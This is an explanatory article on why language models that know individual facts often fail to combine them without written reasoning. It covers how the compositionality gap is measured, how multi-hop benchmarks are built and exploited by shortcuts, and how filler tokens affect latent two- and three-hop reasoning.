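# Why language models that know the facts can fail to combine them: multi-step composition, its tests and its remedies

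## What it means to combine known facts

A large language model produces text by predicting it one piece at a time, and it picks up many facts as it learns to do this. Multi-step composition means combining several of those facts to answer a question that no single one of them answers. In the usual research example, a model may correctly answer both "Who performed Imagine?" (John Lennon) and "Who was John Lennon's spouse?" (Yoko Ono). These two facts are enough to answer "Who was the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" Yet models often fail on such questions when they have to answer immediately, even if they succeed when they can work step by step, as Balesni, Korbak and Evans describe in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024).

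Each of the two smaller questions asks for a single-hop fact, meaning one stored relation between two things. The larger question is multi-hop because its answer comes from chaining single-hop facts, in this case two. John Lennon, whom the larger question never names, is the bridge entity. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) write the facts as triplets, (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono), and build a two-hop question wherever one triplet ends with the entity that starts another. In function notation, the question is spouse(performer(Imagine)), and the inner function has to be evaluated first.

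If the model answers "Yoko Ono" straight away, any combining has happened inside the network, and researchers call this latent composition. If it first writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", it is using a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning written out before the final answer. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls these implicit and explicit reasoning.

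A correct answer does not prove that the model combined facts. Plenty of text mentions Imagine and Yoko Ono together, so a model might have taken a shortcut, memorising a link between them and skipping Lennon. Biran and colleagues look for shortcuts by deleting words from the question. If a model still completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with Yoko Ono, they drop that question from the test.

Whether a model composes or memorises has practical consequences. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, use the example of editing a model's knowledge. If Nintendo appoints a new chief executive and an engineer corrects that fact in the model, a model that composes will also correctly name the head of the company behind the NES-101 console, while a model that stored that answer separately will keep giving the old name. Balesni and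 colleagues are concerned with oversight. If models needed written steps even for two hops, people could learn a lot about what a model is doing by reading its reasoning.

### The compositionality gap

The basic measure is the compositionality gap, the share of multi-hop questions that a model gets wrong even though it correctly answers each of the single-hop questions they combine. Studies differ in the denominator they use for this share. Suppose an experimenter asks a model 100 two-hop questions, as well as the two single-hop questions that make up each one.

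| | Two-hop answer right | Two-hop answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both single hops right | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| At least one single hop wrong | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The model fails on 60 questions, but 36 of those failures need no special explanation, since it lacked at least one of the facts. (The 4 correct answers in the same row are luck or shortcuts.) The interesting failures are the 24 in the top row. Call their number F, the number of questions with both hops right K, and the number of all questions N. Then:

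- gap over all questions = F / N = 24 / 100 = 24%
- gap over questions with both hops known = F / K = 24 / 60 = 40%

The first figure equals the second multiplied by K / N, the share of questions for which the model has both facts. It therefore depends on both how much a model knows and how well it combines facts. A second model that has both facts for only 20 questions and fails on 15 of them would have a gap of 15% over all questions, lower than the first model's 24%, but 75% over the questions for which it has both facts. It combines facts far worse than the first model but scores better on the first measure because it has both facts for so few questions.

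Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, extend a finding by Press and colleagues on the GPT-3 models, and their paper shows how easily the gap's two possible denominators get mixed up. They define the gap as a proportion of examples, but plot it as a proportion of the examples where the model solves every hop. Other studies use the second denominator throughout. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, measure *latent composability*, the share of right answers among questions whose single hops the model knows, after removing questions it could have guessed. This is essentially the complement of the gap. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) applies the same condition to questions such as the birthday of a person's friend. In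 most of its experiments, models that can name the friend and give the friend's birthday still seldom answer the combined question.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, use "gap" more loosely, to mean the drop from single-hop to multi-hop accuracy. Suppose that in the table's second row the model gets exactly one hop right for 30 questions and neither for 10. It then answers 150 of 200 single hops correctly, or 75%, but only 40% of the two-hop questions, a drop of 35 points. This drop is weak evidence on its own that the model has trouble combining facts, because a model that combined them perfectly and never got an answer right by luck would score 60% on the two-hop questions, which is still a drop of 15 points.

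Even K is not fully reliable, because a model can get a single hop right in one wording and wrong in another. Yu and colleagues therefore also required consistent answers across paraphrases before counting a fact as known. In their test of dates and events, on models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, this requirement excluded 15 to 44% of the cases that had passed the usual check. The overall failure rate fell by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, so unreliable knowledge accounts for some of the gap but not all of it.

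### Stored facts, facts in the prompt, and skills

So far the facts have come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the model must recall that Stevie Wonder sang the song and that his mother was Lula. An experimenter can also put both facts into the prompt, the text that the model receives, and then ask the question. The model then doesn't need to recall either fact, but it still has to find the two relevant sentences and link them.

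Where a model gets the facts can make a large difference to whether it can combine them. Balesni and colleagues trained models on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Models that learned the two facts from separate training documents did no better than chance when they had to immediately name the birthplace of Russ's spouse. Models succeeded when both facts were in the same prompt.

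Supplying the facts does not always help this much. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test made of seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three say that someone was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last asks about a year that can be found only by linking two of the others. Guessing gives 33.3%. The models had up to 8 billion parameters and had trained on a trillion tokens of general text, yet most stayed near that level. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers, the standard kind of network, reached about 50%, and most of that advantage vanished when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the facts. Yu and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter chat model invented facts about kinship, positions and numbers, again in the prompt. It answered all the sub-questions correctly in 36 of 165 cases, and in 32 of those 36 it got the main question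 wrong. That is a small sample from one model, but it agrees with the first test. Models of this size can find it hard to combine facts even when the prompt supplies them.

Skills are a third kind of material. One of Khandelwal and Pavlick's 18 tasks is to add 100 to a number and double the result (922 becomes 1022, then 2044). Another is to find a word's opposite and translate it into Spanish ("bogus" becomes "authentic", then "auténtico"). The model needs procedures that work on any suitable input, and it must apply them in the right order, since doubling 922 before adding 100 gives 1944. Most mathematical word problems combine skills in this way. An atomic problem uses one skill or fact. A composed problem links several atomic problems so that the later ones need the answers to the earlier ones.

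This distinction matters when reading results because a model can be good at chaining arithmetic but poor at chaining stored facts, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

### What happens in one forward pass

A model that has both facts can fail to join them in large part because of how it produces text. A model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. As the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats.

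The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates the vector at every position, using the weights and information from earlier positions in the text. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it yields one token. Engineers fix the number of layers when they design the model. Among the models that Biran and colleagues studied, those with 7 or 8 billion parameters have 32 layers and the one with 70 billion has 80.

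To continue the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko", the network has to get from Imagine to Lennon and then from Lennon to Ono in a single pass. The layers run once each, in a fixed order, so the second step has to happen in a higher layer than the first. If Lennon's name emerges at layer 20, only the layers above can use it, because a standard transformer has no connection from a high layer back to a low one.

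Writing the name down supplies that connection by using the text as working memory. Once the model has produced "John Lennon", the next pass starts at the first layer with that name among its inputs. The model then has only a single-hop question left, and can use all its layers to answer it. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) describes this as a loop in which a written token carries an intermediate result out of the network and back in at the first layer, where it sets up the next internal state.

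Writing out steps also changes how much step-by-step work a model can do. Without written steps, the network's depth limits how many computations can follow one another. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that with T written steps, the number can grow to T. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that the added power depends on how many steps the model writes. Two hops demand far less than the problems in those proofs, so depth limits alone can hardly explain why a model with 80 layers fails the Yoko Ono question. Still, written steps helped greatly on a two-hop test that Yang, Kassner and colleagues built to exclude shortcuts. Among the questions whose single hops it knew, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) answered 7.6% correctly when it had to answer directly and 92.8% with a chain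 of thought.

Latent composition differs from chain of thought in that the model generates no intermediate tokens. A user may never see the tokens in a chain of thought. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o4-mini write a long working text before they answer, so a one-word reply can rest on hundreds of written steps. A model can also combine the two methods. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model able to take two hops within each written step could, in principle, reason twice as deep with a chain of the same length.

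The model's weights come from several stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and it gains most of its factual knowledge there. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate answers or worked solutions paired with prompts. In reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, it attempts problems itself, and training reinforces the attempts whose final answers pass an automatic check.

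### Recombining words and rules

The idea of composition is older than language models. In semantics, the study of meaning, the principle of compositionality holds that the meaning of a compound expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on how syntax combines them. It is often attributed to Gottlob Frege, although Rudolf Carnap first stated it explicitly, in 1947. Someone who understands "jump" and "walk twice" will understand "jump twice" without having heard it before, and researchers built tests to find out whether neural networks do the same. In SCAN, by Lake and Baroni (2018), a network translates simple commands into sequences of actions. Networks trained on "jump" only by itself almost always failed when it was combined with other words. In CFQ, by Keysers and colleagues (2020), the task is to translate questions into database queries. The training and test sets use similar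 words and rules but combine them as differently as possible. In COGS, by Kim and Linzen (2020), the task is to translate English sentences into logical form, and some test sentences put a familiar noun into a grammatical role it never had in training. On all three, networks of the time did very well on ordinary test items and far worse on the new combinations. Like multi-hop questions, these tests require combining familiar pieces in unfamiliar ways. But in SCAN, CFQ and COGS the input contains every piece, whereas a question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" omits the performer's name, which is needed to find the answer.

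## How benchmarks test composition, and what can mislead them

Most benchmarks for multi-hop questions give the model a question and a set of short paragraphs. A few of the paragraphs contain the facts it needs, and the rest are distractors, which cover similar subjects but don't help. Research on composition often uses three benchmarks of this kind, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, all based on Wikipedia. They were built in different ways, and how a benchmark is built strongly affects whether a model can find the answer without combining facts.

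### Building questions that need several facts

HotpotQA is the oldest of the three. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) followed the hyperlinks in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles to find related facts, and had crowd workers write about 113,000 questions. A link usually means that two subjects are related, so the linked subject can often serve as a bridge entity. For example, a worker who sees the paragraphs on Radiohead and Thom Yorke can ask for the birth date of Radiohead's singer and songwriter. About one task in four called for a comparison instead, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant had played for more NBA teams. In the usual version, the model gets the two paragraphs that the worker saw plus eight distractors, which a search program picked because their wording resembled the question. A harder version supplies the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

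Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used templates instead of workers to generate the 192,606 questions in 2WikiMultihopQA, the dataset presented in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*. The facts came from Wikidata, a public database of triplets. The triplets (La La Land, distributor, Summit Entertainment) and (Summit Entertainment, founded by, Bernd Eichinger) share an entity, so a template can turn them into a question about the founder of the company that distributed La La Land. The film's paragraph had to name the distributor but not the founder, and the distributor's paragraph had to name the founder.

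The bridge entity is less obvious in some of these questions than in others. Ho and colleagues used 28 logical rules, such as "a father's father is a paternal grandfather", to produce questions like "Who is the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter?" *ConRAG* (2026) points out that this wording gives no hint of the person in between. Other questions combine a bridge with a comparison (does La La Land or Tenet have the older director?) and need four of the ten paragraphs the model always receives, instead of two.

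Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, worked from the bottom up. They took single-hop questions from five existing datasets, each with its answer and source paragraph, and searched for pairs that they could join. One pair went through these steps:

1. The first question is "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma). The second is "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba).
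2. The two can be joined because the first answer is a named entity that the second question mentions, the second answer does not appear in the first question, and the answers come from different paragraphs.
3. Three automatic checks confirm that both mentions of Sam Nujoma refer to the same person. One of them is that a Wikipedia search for each mention returns the same first result.
4. Trained models try the first question without any paragraph. If they can answer it, the researchers discard the pair.
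5. Trained models try the second question with the bridge entity blanked out ("Who succeeded ___?"), given the right paragraph and nine distractors. If they still find Pohamba, the first hop is unnecessary and the researchers discard the pair.
6. A crowd worker merges the two into "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

Blanking out the bridge entity eliminated most candidates. Only 26.5% of the second questions survived.

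Surviving pairs can form chains of three or four hops. To name the currency in the place where Billy Giles died, a model has to get from Giles to Belfast, from Belfast to Northern Ireland, and from there to the pound sterling. Some questions branch, so that the last hop needs two earlier answers. The finished benchmark has 24,814 questions with 20 paragraphs each. Its distractor paragraphs come from the same pool as the useful ones, so a model can't distinguish them by style. A second version pairs every question with an unanswerable copy whose paragraphs lack the answer to one hop.

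Trivedi and colleagues justify this filtering with a small calculation. If a model gets each hop right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all k hops right with probability pᵏ. It may also be able to answer the last hop without the earlier answers, with probability r. If p is 0.9 and there are four hops, answering every hop in turn succeeds about 66% of the time, so a shortcut that works 70% of the time does better. Longer chains make this worse, because pᵏ shrinks and r does not. A good multi-hop question therefore has an r smaller than pᵏ.

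MuSiQue is still in use. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) takes both training and test questions from it.

### Right answers without any combining

The HotpotQA team checked questions by hand and estimated that 92% of their development set was multi-hop. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) examined 100 of the bridge questions together with their paragraphs and judged 27% to be multi-hop.

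One of their examples asks for the former name of the animal protected by a nature reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The reader is meant to learn that the reserve protects the bonobo, then find the bonobo's old name, the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can go straight to it and ignore the reserve. Of the 100 questions, 35 had distractor paragraphs that were similarly easy to rule out, 26 contained a condition that a reader could skip, 8 had never needed two hops, and 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers.

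Min and colleagues also gave graduate students 200 bridge questions with one of the two necessary paragraphs missing. The students' F1, a score out of 100 for how well the words of an answer match the correct one, was 82.1, compared with 87.4 for a group who saw every paragraph. A model that read each paragraph separately, and so could not connect two of them, scored 67.1 on HotpotQA as a whole, when the best systems scored just below 70. Choosing distractors to fool this model cut its score to 46.8, but training it on distractors of that kind raised the score to 60.1.

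2WikiMultihopQA started out with the same weakness. Ho and colleagues' own single-hop model solved about 80% of the questions, so they put those in the training set and kept harder ones for testing. Trivedi and colleagues later compared all three benchmarks by training models that lacked something essential, with these F1 scores:

| What the model or person saw | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
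|---|---|---|---|
| Question and one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| All paragraphs, no question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Question, no paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| People, with question and all paragraphs | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, a model still scored 50 without being given the question, presumably because the questions follow templates that make their subjects easy to predict. Such shortcuts work much less well on MuSiQue, although a model given only a single paragraph still scored 32.

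A model can also answer correctly by recalling a memorised answer instead of combining facts. When Trivedi and colleagues split their data at random, so that the same single-hop questions could occur in both training and test sets, a standard model's score rose from 42.3 to 87.3, and the model given only one paragraph reached 85.1. Their final split keeps training questions, answers and paragraphs out of the test set. This stops a model from reusing answers memorised from MuSiQue's training set, but not those memorised in pretraining. A current language model was probably trained on the Wikipedia articles behind the questions and may have memorised who followed Sam Nujoma. The score of 4.6 without paragraphs comes from a much smaller model, so it is weak evidence of how today's models would do.

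### Testing stored facts without shortcuts

Memory is harder to control for when the test supplies no paragraphs and the model has to use stored facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues illustrate this with the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But a model could skip 1984 if it has memorised a link between Johansson and the United States, or it could ignore Johansson and guess the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

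They found that the first of these problems was widespread in Compositional Celebrities, the test Press and colleagues had used to measure the compositionality gap. For 85% of its questions, the first entity and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a single public training corpus. The figure was 100% for questions about the capital of a person's home country.

Their replacement, called SOCRATES, started with about 100,000 candidate questions. They could not inspect most models' training data, so they searched 4.8 billion documents from six public corpora and removed every question whose first entity and answer occurred in the same document. They also removed questions with an obvious bridge, such as the country the University of Washington is in. After these exclusions, 7,232 questions remained.

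Yang, Kassner and colleagues further filtered the questions for each model. They used Biran and colleagues' check for guessing, removing a question if the model still got it right when "the person" replaced "Scarlett Johansson". They also removed it if the model wrote out the bridge entity or listed several possible answers. They then calculated latent composability on the remaining questions whose single hops the model knew.

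Comparing models on this measure can mislead, because each model knows a different set of facts. The comparisons therefore included only questions whose single-hop facts all the models knew.

The researchers tested 41 models from 2024 or earlier. The best two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, had a latent composability of 8.4% and 7.6%. Their scores were 82.6% and 84.5% when the bridge entity was a country, but only 6.7% and 5.7% when it was a year. The researchers suspect that facts about countries appear together more often in training data. The type of bridge entity made much less difference when the models used a chain of thought.

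The low overall figure depends heavily on the mix of questions. The bridge entity is a year in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions (96%), and 4,484 questions are of a single type, which asks who won a prize, such as the Nobel Prize in Literature, in the year someone was born. The filter caused this imbalance by removing most questions of other types. So the 8% is mostly a score for years, and the 80% for countries comes from at most 166 questions. Neither is a good estimate of how well a model combines facts in general.

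Without the filtering, latent composability on a comparable set of questions was about three times as high. OLMo 7B provided a small amount of cleaner evidence, because its training data is public and Yang, Kassner and colleagues could confirm that the first entity and the answer never appeared in the same training sequence. The model knew the single hops of 110 two-hop questions at some stage of training. It answered 13 of these questions correctly at some stage, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the single hops first. Latent composition did occur, but rarely in a model of that size.

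### Wrong answers from models that can combine

A benchmark can also make a model look worse at composition than it is, for instance by counting facts that the model knows only unreliably. Yu and colleagues guard against this with their paraphrase check, which is the first gate of what they call a double-gate protocol. At the second gate, the model has to answer each sub-question correctly when it is asked separately. The model's answer to the main question counts only if the case passes both gates, and the residual failure rate is the share of these cases that the model gets wrong.

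Their benchmark has 390 questions about the dates of historical events. A question of depth 4 might give the model four events, such as the discovery of penicillin and the moon landing, to put in order. Three models with almost the same single-hop knowledge (88 to 90% on the stability measure) differed greatly on questions that needed just two facts:

| Model | How it was trained after pretraining | Residual failures at depth 2 |
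|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning with checked answers | 0 of 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 3 of 25 |
| DeepHermes-3 | Imitation of written reasoning | 9 of 19 |

The gap between the first and last models is 47 percentage points, but it is based on very few questions. The training method also may not be the cause, since DeepHermes-3 builds on Llama 3 and Qwen3 does not.

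A second experiment avoids that problem by starting from one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and training it in three ways on the same questions of depth 2 and 4. Single-hop knowledge stayed between 85 and 89%. At depth 4, the original model failed on 69.8% of the questions that passed both gates. The failure rate was 63.8% after training to imitate the correct answers, 76.9% after training to imitate full reasoning, and 24.5% after reinforcement learning. This is better evidence that the training method matters, but the reinforcement learning run used 120 questions, exactly the number that the benchmark contains at those two depths, so the model may have practised on the test itself. At depths it was not trained on, reinforcement learning reduced the failure rate less, from 78.9% to 59.5% at depth 6 and from 81.1% to 74.2% at depth 8.

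Putting events in order requires several facts but, unlike the Yoko Ono question, no bridge entity. The prompt also let the models write up to four sentences of reasoning before answering. When Yu and colleagues turned on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode, which allows longer reasoning, the model corrected 13 of 18 failures at depth 4 and 7 of 10 at depth 6.

Marking and wording produce false failures too. Yu and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge the answers. In a check of 225 answers, it accepted only 56.5% of those that a human judge accepted. The check deliberately included many borderline answers, so the error rate on ordinary ones is probably lower, but the true failure rates are still likely to be below the published ones. In related tests, they reviewed 251 apparent failures and attributed 70 to formatting or scoring.

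The form of the prompt had a large effect. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 122 questions whose facts it knew, in three formats. It got 26.2% right when the prompt asked for brief reasoning, 19.7% when it asked for just an answer in a fixed format, and 15.6% when it asked in plain text, where the model declined to answer 45.9% of the time. The model gave the same final answer in all three formats for only 24 questions. A failure on one phrasing is therefore weak evidence that a model can't combine two facts.

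Teaching a model invented facts prevents it from relying on memorised answers, but the training itself may cause failures. Yang, Kassner and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can make models hallucinate and use their knowledge less efficiently. Balesni and colleagues' models could not name the birthplace of Russ's spouse, perhaps partly because they had learned about Russ in an unusual way.

### Invented worlds and generated arithmetic

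Researchers can instead put unfamiliar facts in the prompt. For example, they can alter real articles so that a model relying on memory will give the old answer. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) explains that it is difficult to keep the altered articles consistent. If researchers move Mozart's birth to 2025, they must also remove any suggestion in Beethoven's article that the two might have met.

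PhantomWiki tests models on fictional worlds, and because each evaluation can use a new one, a model can't have memorised the answers. A program generates family trees and friendships, gives each character a date of birth, a job and a hobby, and writes a short article about each from templates. It then uses grammar rules to build questions by nesting one relation inside another, from someone's friend to the nephew of a friend of a birdwatcher. A logic program finds every correct answer.

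A question's wording doesn't always show how many steps it requires. The articles mention only immediate family, so a model must find a person's nephew by looking for the son of a sibling. Finding a second cousin takes five steps. Gong and colleagues can also change the number of characters independently of the questions' difficulty. A small world fits into the prompt and mainly tests reasoning. With more than about a thousand characters, the articles exceed the 128,000 tokens that models such as GPT-4o could read at once, and the model needs a search tool. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell sharply as the numbers of steps and articles both grew.

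*GSM-∞* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also known as GSM-Infinite, does something similar for arithmetic. It starts with a graph in which each node is a quantity and the connections show how to calculate one quantity from others. If eggs cost twice as much as tomatoes, for example, a connection runs from the price of tomatoes to the price of eggs. A program turns the graph into a word problem and counts the operations in the shortest solution, so researchers can generate as many problems as they want at each level of difficulty. By contrast, the test set of GSM8K, a popular collection of school math problems, has only 26 problems that need exactly eight operations.

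Zhou and colleagues also use better distractors. They add quantities that depend on the ones in the real problem but don't affect its answer, and the extra sentences look just like the useful ones. Many other long-document tests pad a short problem with irrelevant text, which a search program can easily filter out. On one of those tests, systems that retrieved 2,048 of the 8,192 tokens scored 82.4% and 98.4%. On Zhou and colleagues' test, retrieval systems did far worse than a model that read the whole text.

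Across 17 models, accuracy declined steadily as the number of operations grew, and it declined faster with longer texts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored nearly four times as high as the best earlier models on problems without distractors. Models also did worse when they had to work backwards, for instance to find the number of monkeys in a zoo from the total number of animals. The scores date from early 2025, but the generator can always produce harder problems.

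### When the right documents are not enough

Invented families and school arithmetic are very different from the material that specialists work with. Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a chemistry benchmark called ChemComp from the introductions of recent research papers. They used language models to extract relations between chemicals, connect them in a network, and write questions that follow paths through it. Each hop on a path comes from a different text. The benchmark has 1,188 questions of one to four hops.

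One study tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without the passages that contain the answers. Without the passages, the models got 34% right on average, and none reached 50%. With exactly the right passages, the average rose to 66%. On chemistry questions from HotpotQA, the models got 49% right without the passages and 79% with them. Models that reason at length before answering gained slightly more from the passages than the others, going from 35% to 69%.

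About a third of the answers were wrong even when the model had no searching to do. These errors can't all be attributed to failed composition. Chemists who reviewed 120 questions rated 12 of them poor, mostly because more than one answer was valid, and questions with more hops tended to be worse. Some of the benchmark's questions have only one hop. Khodadad and colleagues also did not require models to answer every hop correctly before counting a failure, so some errors may come from misreading a single passage. Still, if the sample is representative, faulty questions explain at most about 10 of the 34 points, which leaves many errors by models that had all the information they needed.

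The benchmarks complement one another, since each controls for something that others leave open:

| Test | What it isolates | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Finding and linking facts for questions that people wrote | Whether the model needed more than one paragraph |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Chains and comparisons with a known path of facts | Whether the model exploited patterns in the templates |
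| MuSiQue | Chains of two to four hops in which later hops depend on earlier answers | Whether a model that has read Wikipedia is remembering the answer |
| SOCRATES | Latent composition of stored facts, with known shortcuts removed | How well models combine facts in general, since 96% of its bridge entities are years |
| Double-gate test | Failures that remain when single-hop knowledge is stable | Latent composition, or chaining through a bridge entity |
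| PhantomWiki | Reasoning over unfamiliar facts, separately from searching for them | Whether the model can combine facts stored in its weights |
| GSM-∞ | The effect of more operations and more distracting text | Whether skill at arithmetic carries over to factual questions |
| ChemComp | Use of specialist documents when search is perfect | Whether an error comes from reading, combining or a faulty question |

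## Answering multi-hop questions without written steps

*oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) tested BERT and RoBERTa, which were among the leading language models at the time. Both are small by today's standards and fill in a missing word instead of continuing a text. The models had to answer questions such as "When did the band where John Lennon played first form?" by choosing from three possible answers, with the wrong ones close to the right one. The researchers first trained the models on all the single-hop facts, including those behind the test questions, and then on multi-hop questions.

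The five models scored between 46% and 53% at best, compared with 33% for guessing. A simpler network without BERT's kind of pretraining reached 54%. When the researchers deleted almost everything from the question except the names it depended on, average accuracy fell by at most 4 points. The models had probably learned patterns in the names and answers instead of working through the question.

The larger RoBERTa model did no better at chaining skills. Without extra training, it could tell which of two people was older 98% of the time. But when a sentence listed three people's ages and the model had to say whether the first, second or third person was oldest, it was right only 29% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

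These scores count every question, including those whose facts a model had not learned. Press and colleagues, who introduced the compositionality gap in 2022, avoided this problem by asking about each hop separately. Their test, Compositional Celebrities, has about 8,600 two-hop questions. Each one links a celebrity's country or year of birth to a fact about that country or year, such as the calling code of the country where Frida Kahlo was born.

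OpenAI's GPT-3 failed on about 40% of the two-hop questions for which it had answered both single-hop questions correctly. This share stayed roughly the same from the smallest GPT-3 model to the largest, which has 175 billion parameters. Larger models were no better at combining the facts they knew, and they answered more two-hop questions correctly mainly because they knew more facts.

Results varied widely around the average. When asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a celebrity was born, GPT-3 got about 80% of the single hops right but only 1.2% of the combined questions. It did better on combined questions when it was more confident of the two separate answers. The shortcuts that Yang, Kassner and colleagues later found in this test may have made the gap look smaller than it was.

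### Chaining through numbers

Later models do much better, even on questions that leave little room for memorised links. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, built a test in which the bridge entities are mostly whole numbers. One of its three-hop questions uses selenium's atomic number to pick out a US state by the order in which the states joined the union, and then asks for that state's motto. The model has to go through these steps without writing any of them:

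1. The atomic number of selenium is 34.
2. The 34th state to join the union was Kansas.
3. The motto of Kansas is "Ad astra per aspera".

Every chain starts with a question whose answer is a number, such as an element's atomic number, the age at which someone died or how many seats a state has in the House of Representatives. The next question can use that number to identify another element, a state, or the winner of an Oscar or Nobel Prize in 1900 plus the number. A further hop can ask for the state's flower or the day of the month the winner was born. Some of these answers are also numbers, so the chain can continue to a fourth hop.

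Numbers are useful here because they connect otherwise unrelated things. Few documents are likely to mention both selenium and the motto of Kansas. Greenblatt also chose question types with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would succeed less than 5% of the time, and applied the same limit to the intermediate values. The test avoids phrases like "the 17th US president", because that phrase appears next to Andrew Johnson's name so often that a model may treat it as another name for him.

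The questions themselves seem sound. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of them correctly when it could reason in writing, and 99.7% of the single hops. Without written steps, models did much worse:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, without filler | 46% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4, without filler | 17% | 5% |
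| GPT-4, in its best setting | 9.7% | 3.9% |

Filler here means the numbers from 1 to 300, written in the prompt between the question and the answer. All the models scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

These percentages are shares of all questions, including those whose facts the model didn't know. This hardly matters for Opus 4.5, which knew nearly every fact, but GPT-4 may have failed partly because it knew fewer of them. Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4, perhaps because it is smaller, as its much lower price suggests.

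Accuracy drops more steeply at four hops than accumulated errors alone would predict. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions, which require one join between facts. If each further join also worked 60% of the time, the model would get 36% of three-hop questions right, close to its actual score of 34%, and about 22% of four-hop questions, well above chance. This comparison is rough because the mix of questions changes with the number of hops, but the model seems to lack the capacity for a third join.

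Gemini's scores are less certain because Google doesn't let users switch off the model's reasoning. To prevent reasoning, Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply for it, showed it 20 examples of immediate answers, and marked a reply as wrong if any reasoning came back with it. The model may still have reasoned sometimes without the service returning the reasoning, but Greenblatt put the chance that this greatly inflated the results at a bit less than 10%. The near-chance scores on four-hop questions support that judgement, because a model using hidden reasoning should have done well on them.

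The test also covers a narrow range of facts, and scores depend on which facts are chosen. On two-hop questions limited to elements and the order in which states joined the union, which Greenblatt expected to be more familiar, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%, possibly because it knows award winners unusually well and these questions leave them out. Gemini's 60% therefore doesn't measure how often it can combine two facts in general.

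### Why meaningless text can help

It seems odd that counting to 300 helps a model name a Nobel laureate. The numbers contain no information about the question, and the model can't use them to write down intermediate answers because it doesn't choose them.

Filler, such as 300 numbers after the question, gives the model many more positions where it can look up facts and do calculations before it has to answer. The number of layers stays the same, so the model can do more work in parallel but can't carry out a longer sequence of steps.

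Early models couldn't use filler tokens for extra computation. In 2023, researchers replaced a model's chain of thought with dots and found no benefit. In 2024, others showed that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only with training designed for it. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) reported that newer models could use it without such training. Filler raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition maths problems, with no written reasoning.

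Repeating the question several times helped about as much as adding filler. One likely reason it helped is that each position in a transformer can only use the text up to that point. When the phrase "the atomic number of selenium" first appears, the words that show what the number is for may not have appeared yet. When the phrase is repeated, the entire question comes before it.

But repetition may also just make the task clearer. With no examples in the prompt, Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% on a test of adding two facts when the question appeared once and 84.7% when it appeared five times. Adding ten examples to the repeated question raised the score only to 85.7%, so repetition seems to have substituted for the examples. Greenblatt could not explain why.

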